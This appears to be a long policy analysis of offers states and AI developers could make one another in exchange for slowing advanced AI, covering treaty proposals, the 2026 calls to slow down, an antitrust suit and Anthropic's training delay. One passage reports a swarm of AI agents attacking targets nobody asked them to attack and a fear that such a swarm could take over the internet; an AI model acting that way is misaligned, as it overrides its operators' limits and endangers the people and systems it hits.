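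A state that receives a reactor also remains dependent on its supplier, unlike a state that receives knowledge. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Those eleven could punish a cheater by cutting off its fuel, but nobody can take back a training method once another state has learned it. Computer chips and access to hosted models are more like fuel, because the supplier can stop providing them.

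Any such leverage weakens when suppliers compete, because a country that dislikes one supplier's conditions can try another. Energy for Growth Hub's *The Global Race for Nuclear Energy Agreements* (2025) counts 118 nuclear cooperation memoranda signed by Russia since 2005, 104 by the United States and 63 by China. An American offer of AI technology in exchange for restraint would likewise have less leverage if China offered something similar without the condition.

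Timing may be an even greater obstacle. Suppliers took until 1992, more than two decades after the NPT, to agree on inspections of every nuclear site in a recipient state. The model's deal also works best when each discovery is unlikely to be decisive, because the laggard can then expect benefits over a long period. If both states believe the breakthrough is only a few discoveries away, the laggard would be giving up its chance of winning in return for very few benefits.

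## What a leading state could offer allies and rivals

Governments have not yet struck a bargain over advanced AI like the one in the nuclear treaty, but several writers have drafted terms. Most assume the United States, as the leader, would make the offer. An ally or a poorer country might adopt common safety rules in return for AI services. A rival such as China would have to stop or limit its own most advanced work, and would want to know what would protect it afterwards.

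### What a state can share

A leading government has two strategic reasons to share. Sharing can draw other countries into a coalition with common safety rules, or it can secure the government's own lead, giving it time to slow down and test its systems. Securing that lead may involve deals with both competitors and allies. A competitor might receive AI tools for defense if it stopped its riskiest projects and did not steal the leader's models. Taiwan might receive stronger military protection if it kept supplying the leader with chips.

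Clare and colleagues group the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Resources include computing power, data and knowledge of training methods. These are most useful to a country that wants its own AI industry, but they can also spread dangerous capabilities. Access is easier to arrange, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries, but it can make the recipient dependent on a supplier who may exploit that dependence. Money is the most flexible benefit, though it gives the recipient no part in developing the technology.

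A government may not accept much restraint in exchange for ordinary access to AI models, because companies already sell that access cheaply. Clare and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced commercial models was falling fast.

Besides money and AI itself, a leading state can offer other countries security and a say in decisions about AI. Security might mean a military guarantee, better defenses against missiles or engineered diseases, or a commitment not to build certain weapons. A say might mean helping to choose the tests for new models, or voting on whether to release them.

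A vote of that kind is power-sharing, which differs from benefit-sharing in that it shifts the balance of power. The line between the two is blurred. Supervised use of a model over the internet is a benefit, because the supplier can monitor the recipient's use and switch the service off. A copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is closer to power, because the recipient can run the model unsupervised. Even money becomes power if the sum is large enough and the giver cannot take it back.

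### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a bargain between governments. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a coalition open to most states that accepted its terms. Members would hold their own developers to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep non-members from undermining either commitment.

The benefits are partly meant to compensate for the burden of the safety rules. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose from subsidized use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead the drafting of this list, because many poorer countries feel that earlier programs, such as the IAEA's, fell short of their promises.

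To detect cheating, experts from an international body would conduct inspections, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

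This offer suits countries that cannot make such chips themselves, but most of those countries have no frontier developer to restrain. The safety rules would mainly burden the United States and a few others, and no one could easily expel the United States. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments might be lenient with their leading companies or their own AI projects for national security reasons. He leaves open whether China could join. If China builds an independent chip industry, the threat of exclusion will be much weaker there.

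The bargain may also look less generous to the countries receiving the benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, cite global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic samples for research but usually failed to get the resulting products. They expect the rivalry between the United States and China to turn AI benefits into a tool of influence, much like foreign aid. They suggest that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, could demand the means to develop AI themselves as well as access to foreign models.

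### An offer to a rival that has already lost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested a deal with China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The United States and its allies would first build a decisive lead. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the allies would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

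The order matters because, according to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to speed up every field of science and technology and so give its owner a decisive military advantage. The size of the US lead is also the safeguard against Chinese cheating, since a country that far behind would gain little by breaking the rules, but China has no comparable protection if the United States breaks its promise.

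An offer made after the race is decided cannot slow it. It may even speed it up, because each side will want to dictate the terms. The offer could still be useful if it kept a desperate loser from attacking the winner's data centers. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner that a cooperative strategy towards China would serve the American national interest much better than an adversarial one.

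### A rival that fears domination more than poverty

A hypothetical example shows why money may not persuade a rival state. Suppose each of two governments values dominating the other at 100, being dominated at −100, and the present balance of power at 0. A deal would also give each government ordinary economic benefits worth 20. The laggard has a one in four chance of winning the race, so it values racing at 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 100 = −50.

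| What the laggard accepts | Worth to the laggard |
| --- | --- |
| No deal, so the race goes on | −50 |
| Economic benefits, after which the leader dominates | −80 |
| The same benefits, plus a promise not to dominate that has an even chance of holding | −30 |
| The same benefits, plus an equal share of control | 20 |

The laggard refuses the economic benefits on their own, and they would have to be worth more than 50 to change its mind. If the leader also promises not to dominate, benefits of 20 are enough, provided the laggard thinks the leader is more than 30% likely to keep the promise. Aschenbrenner's offer would work in this example even if the laggard gave the promise no weight, because a laggard with less than a one in ten chance of winning would accept the benefits alone.

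Equal control satisfies the laggard but not the leader, for whom racing is worth 50 and equal control only 20. But suppose the race may end in a disaster worth −200 to each side, and any deal would remove that risk. The leader then prefers equal control if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 12%, and the laggard accepts benefits alone if it thinks the chance is above 20%. A leader that sees little danger will therefore offer only benefits, and a laggard that also sees little danger will turn them down.

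Some analysts describe the American–Chinese rivalry in similar terms, although real governments do not assign such numbers. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, attributes the technology race to the two countries' different preferences for the world order. It also accuses China of a long history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to prevent their enforcement. An American government that shares this view will hesitate to give China anything before it shows restraint, and China will hesitate to show restraint first.

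### A joint American–Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would give the rival equal power from the start. They reject two simpler deals, an agreement to give up advanced AI and a promise to share every new model. Under the first, countries would lose AI's medical, scientific and economic uses along with the military ones, whereas countries that build fewer nuclear weapons can spend the savings on something more useful. The second would be cheap to keep, since software costs almost nothing to copy, but either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one.

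Their alternative is to merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment into the joint laboratory, which would train a single base model and then adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also have roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Otherwise one might be able to run thousands of times as many copies as the other.

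Each country would get the best available model and the means to use it, and in return would give up its chance of dominating the other. The safeguard is that, as long as the laboratory stays ahead of every other developer, each government knows its rival has nothing better.

That safeguard works only if neither government holds much back. Suppose each has 100 units of computing power for research and puts 80 into the laboratory. The laboratory then has 160 units, eight times as many as either country could use in secret. If one government instead keeps 70 for a secret project, the laboratory has only 110, and that government's researchers can bring home whatever they learn at the laboratory. Goldstein and Salib do not describe how the two countries would check for such projects. The countries would probably need to count and monitor each other's chips, as they would under an agreement to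 stop.

The even split would also be a very large concession by the country with more computing power. If the United States had three quarters of the two countries' combined inference compute, it would have to transfer a third of its own to China. Chips in Chinese data centers would be hard to recover if the deal broke down.

Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to take more care than two competitors, because neither side would fear losing the race by being cautious. By pooling the best researchers and the most computing power, the laboratory could still reach dangerous capabilities earlier than either country would alone, so the restraint would come from extra safety work rather than a slower pace.

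### The Intelsat model

Other proposals give partners a minority share of control. They draw on Intelsat, an organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite communications system. Members invested and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to the technical information. At first they also had to accept a single global system instead of setting up regional ones.

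The United States had the technology to build the Intelsat satellite system alone. It chose a joint project largely to win influence in developing countries at the Soviet Union's expense, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep a majority. But important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some European members. It also agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped its vote at 40%.

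Intelsat covered the globe within five years and held a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. It is good evidence that allies will accept a minority share when their alternative is weak. European governments considered threatening to build a competing system but realized they lacked the technology. Intelsat is much weaker evidence about rivals, since the Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system in 1971.

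Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history, which the research group describes as a work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Outsiders could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries "in good standing".

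Unlike a windfall clause, this offer would share benefits only with countries in good standing. A country would earn that standing by verifiably not training models above a set size without permission and by not attacking members. In return, it would receive cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

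To stop the United States from seizing the project, half of the data centers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut the data centers down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

These safeguards protect allies but would do little to reassure China. The plan invites China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly to make that easier. But China would hold no switch and no part of the weights. As a country in good standing, it would receive about 0.9% of the shares. If the project earned $10 trillion a year, China would get about $90 billion, or a little over $60 per person, while the United States would get $5.2 trillion. Even if China also bought all 23% of the shares on sale,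 it could not block a major decision, because those need two thirds of the votes and the United States and the other founders would together have 67%.

For a government that cares mostly about income, $90 billion a year would be a generous reward for holding back. In the hypothetical example, though, the money comes with a promise not to dominate, and its appeal depends almost entirely on whether China believes that promise.

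Forethought's plan would also make development faster at first. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is a lead big enough to let the project pause later, but its rivals would have to trust it to do so.

### An offer to states that halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction, wants the leading state to stop as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by its governance team, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades.

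The draft's main benefit is the assurance that nobody else is building superintelligence. It promises no share of a windfall. Members could keep using existing AI and develop safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars, and only members could own or run the chips for activities that needed international supervision. Reluctant countries might also be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would govern the agreement alongside the United States from the beginning, as one of the first two members of its executive council.

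The restraint is severe. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ for its R1 model, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also restricts research into better training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, such methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, one more year of research would let a run at the limit match one that previously needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the number used for R1.

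Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and both governments could check on each other independently. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Those that worked towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures to disrupt the work.

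This offer addresses a rival's fear of domination more directly than money does, because the leader stops trying to get further ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up America's technological lead. In the invented example, a halt that preserved the present balance but brought no new economic benefits would be worth 0 to both sides. The laggard would accept it at once. The leader would accept only if it put the chance of disaster above 20%, whereas the threshold for accepting equal control of a shared project is 12%. Allowing continued use of existing AI would narrow that difference.

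Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree. They also thought that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

### Access that the leader can cut off

The power to cut off a service protects the leading state against cheating, but it makes the offer less valuable to a country that would have to close its own program.

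Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on a national AI program that provides services worth $30 billion. A leading state offers equally good services for free if the country closes the program. The country saves $10 billion a year, but if the leading state cuts it off, rebuilding takes three years and the country loses $90 billion in services. The deal is worth taking only if the chance of a cutoff is below about 11% a year. If the country spends $3 billion a year to keep a core team that could rebuild within one year, it can accept a cutoff risk of up to about 23% a year.

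Countries can more easily accept a deal that halts their programs without dismantling them, although such a deal also lets them cheat more quickly. The leading state could also deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it ended the service it supplies without cause. Neither arrangement solves the commitment problem if the leading state becomes too powerful to punish.

Some allies may accept dependence because they could not build frontier models anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the United States support useful AI applications abroad so that other countries would feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This approach may lead some countries to drop expensive national projects without requiring them to promise anything.

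Offering access to American AI is unlikely to work on China. CNAS (2025) argued that China would not stay "hooked" on American AI, because its government is determined to become self-reliant. The US would also be most likely to cut off access during a military crisis, when a cutoff would harm China most.

### Whether sharing models spreads the danger

Giving a country the weights themselves protects it from being cut off, since the supplier can't take them back. But the recipient can then remove the model's safeguards, train it further or lose it to thieves. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can't withdraw the copies other governments hold, as it could a service it hosts. O'Keefe similarly argues that poorly designed benefit-sharing could let a country leave the agreement and keep the computing power and weights it had received.

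A leader can reduce these risks by sharing models a generation or more behind its best, limiting how fast they run, or offering only specialized systems. Clare and colleagues think defensive applications carry fewer risks than most other forms of sharing. A system that detects disease outbreaks would be hard to turn into a weapon, but one that finds software flaws so they can be fixed could also help an attacker. All these limits make the offer less attractive to a country giving up a frontier program.

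Joint projects have a similar weakness because they bring more governments and staff close to the most sensitive technology. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would be hard or even impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Forethought's split weights and strict security only partly address this, because they protect the finished model better than they protect researchers' knowledge of how to build it.

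Goldstein and Salib see a benefit in that kind of leak because it keeps the two rivals evenly matched. Their argument is strongest if the main danger is war between the superpowers. If the main danger is instead that a developer loses control of its AI or that criminals obtain it, each additional copy adds to the risk even when the balance of power stays the same.

### What the United States and China have offered so far

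American offers have mostly concerned chips. A rule issued at the end of the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; a large middle group; and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which could not buy advanced chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. That December, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, without requiring any limit on what Chinese developers build with them.

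The administration has also worked to bring friendly countries into its own network. Israel and Qatar joined an American-led framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). CNAS had earlier advised attaching safeguards to American-backed data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. Such conditions restrain the recipient, but they are meant to protect the American lead, not to slow development overall.

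China's most visible offer is to developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, which works out to about 1,000 a year across all of them.

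The new organization's founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United States was not among the founding members. Neither the organization's published aims nor Xi's promise requires a member to limit its AI development in exchange for help. That makes it harder to persuade states to accept a bargain like Chips for Peace.

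During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this separately from an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and does not describe either as conditional on the other. Technology restrictions went into the next round of trade talks along with tariffs, rare earths and Chinese purchases, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The United States could therefore still offer to relax those restrictions in return for limits on AI, but there is no public sign that it has.

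In November, before the next meeting between Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

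At their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side is reported to have given the other money, chips or access to models in return for this restraint. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit either country's development of more powerful systems.

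These steps resemble the opening stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which starts with openness and confidence-building long before any halt. An incident channel and shared testing methods could help each government learn how the other judges danger. But they do not let either government inspect the other's data centers, which it would need to do before rewarding the other's restraint.

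## What developers offered one another in the 2026 calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and the leaders of three competing developers publicly agreed the same day. Rival AI companies do not appear to have done this before. They discussed outside inspection, shared standards and regulation, but there is no public sign that any of them offered a competitor money, shares or technology in return for restraint.

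### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

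Companies would keep training new models under the plan, but would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other developers.
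- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

### The replies and the White House Accord

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed "more cautiously". As reported, these replies supported slowing down but did not commit anyone to a particular pace.

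President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and misbehavior, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent evaluator should check it again, and a board committee should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

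None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord did bring in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not publicly backed Amodei on September 12.

### No share of the gains

Amodei's three steps, the terms of the accord and the reported replies do not include a share of profits, company stock or access to models as a reward for holding back. If anything, Amodei assured developers that they would not have to share, writing that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

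In Gan's model, a common rule on pace removes most of the risk of catastrophe even if the winner keeps the whole prize. But the rule has to bind every company, and those that are behind have the least reason to accept it. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front, and a laggard gives up some of its chance to catch up. In return it gets a safer race, but it would also get that if only the others slowed down.

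China would get little more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also backs three bills related to restraining China. China would therefore be offered a safer race, but not the chips or models that writers on benefit-sharing have suggested offering.

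The income support and investment accounts that Amodei had suggested earlier in the year would go to the public whether or not any company slowed down. OpenAI promises in its Charter to help a careful competitor, but only one already close to building general AI, and this promise played no reported part in the September replies.

Anthropic publishes safety methods that its rivals can adopt, which makes it easier for them to be cautious. But a company that keeps racing can use the methods too, so the benefit, like that of an unconditional pledge, doesn't depend on slowing down.

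### The inducements that companies did use

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure pushes others to copy them. His main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

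The table compares this kind of pressure with the other inducements in the 2026 proposals.

| Inducement | How it encourages restraint | What a company loses by racing anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | One company shows that a precaution is affordable | Nothing directly |
| Reputation | Recruits and customers prefer careful companies | Some recruits and sales |
| Verification | Outside evaluators report whether a company keeps its commitments | The ability to race unnoticed |
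| Matching steps | Each company holds back as long as the others do | Its rivals' restraint |
| Law | The government sets limits for everyone | Possibly the right to train or release a model |

Example and reputation can induce companies to take precautions when the burden is small compared with the benefit of attracting recruits. They are much weaker inducements to slow down, since a company that falls behind may lose more recruits and customers than it gains by being cautious.

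Together, verification and matching steps can strongly encourage restraint, even if no money changes hands. In an invented example, two companies compete for a prize of 100, and each wins 50 on average if both are careful. A careful company starts racing as soon as it learns that its rival is racing. Racing first yields 64 if the rival never finds out and 30 if it finds out immediately, so being careful is better whenever the chance of discovery is above about 41%.

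A promise to share would lower that threshold. If the winner also owed 10 to a careful loser, a 28% chance of discovery would be enough. A conditional payment also requires someone to establish who was careful, and the same evaluators could do this. Amodei's first step would therefore supply something conditional offers have lacked, although he did not propose it for that purpose.

Evaluators have to be independent for any of this to work, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would be. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. Evaluators on ordinary salaries would sit beside Anthropic employees earning several times as much, and would eventually apply for jobs there. If the AI industry's funders paid them equally well, they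 would depend on the people they were supposed to check. This criticism applies more to voluntary evaluation than to the legally required kind that Amodei also wants.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law lets a company slow down on its own, but it treats an agreement between competitors differently, because agreeing to improve products more slowly can hurt customers in much the same way as agreeing to raise prices.

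Four consumers who pay for chatbots made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI sued all four companies on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They sued on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation. If they win, they could receive three times their losses.

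The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' responses as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

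A court may not treat a few supportive posts as an agreement. Still, the lawsuit shows why matching steps are hard to arrange, since the promises that would do most to change a rival's behavior also carry the greatest legal risk. A company would reassure its competitors most by saying "we will slow down if you do", but that sentence would also be a plaintiff's best evidence. Adding a payment would increase the risk, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that a drug company may violate antitrust law when it pays a competitor to delay a rival product.

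Developers could argue that slowing down makes their products safer, but the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on engineers' fees limits that defense. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thought the decision arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against lost competition. Others thought courts could already tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

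Many developers wanted guidance from the antitrust authorities. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. Such a letter would make a joint slowdown less risky, but would not prevent consumers from suing.

Broader legal protection looks unlikely. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a wide exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

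If the government set the pace, the companies would not need to agree on anything. Amodei's essay of November 30 outlines a law that would go some way toward this. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would have to admit evaluators and submit to testing by government agencies or licensed organizations. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

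### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a company statement that such a pause would "change who the front-runner is". In the November essay, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a limited step alone by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

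Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company also began a trial of the waiting period before using new models to improve their successors, but set the period at 14 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping for that long. But Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

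The waiting period could matter more. Lifland's group expects a 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the longer wait would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

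Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky because an employee would probably expose it. Evaluators inside the company could answer the question for its competitors.

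Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That might encourage other companies to try a delay, though there were also rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which could explain part of the rise.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic wants other companies to match its delay. But the length of the delay depends on Anthropic's own progress in safety and security, not on what competitors do, so competitors can benefit from the delay without slowing down themselves.

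A company that trusts itself more than its rivals would find a longer pause harder to justify. Another of the post's readers, Roger Dearnaley, gave a hypothetical in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. With those odds, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

### A leader that asks everyone to slow down

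Karpf's main objection is that Amodei would trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for restraint. In September it was profitable, competing successfully with OpenAI and preparing to go public. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei's plan would also require competitors to adopt tests that Anthropic already used. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Altman, by contrast, had postponed OpenAI's listing on safety grounds, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

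A common pace makes the leader harder to overtake, but the leader can also lose more from it than anyone else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that help grows with each new model, a leader that slows down gives up the chance to pull further ahead.

Amodei says that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He also questions its strategy. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals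 to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their precautions, and he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate.

Anthropic could have eased some of this suspicion by offering part of its future gains to competitors that accepted the same limits. The offer would have compensated them for the advantage that a common pace gives the leader. Under present law, though, it would probably have carried more legal risk than anything else in the essay.
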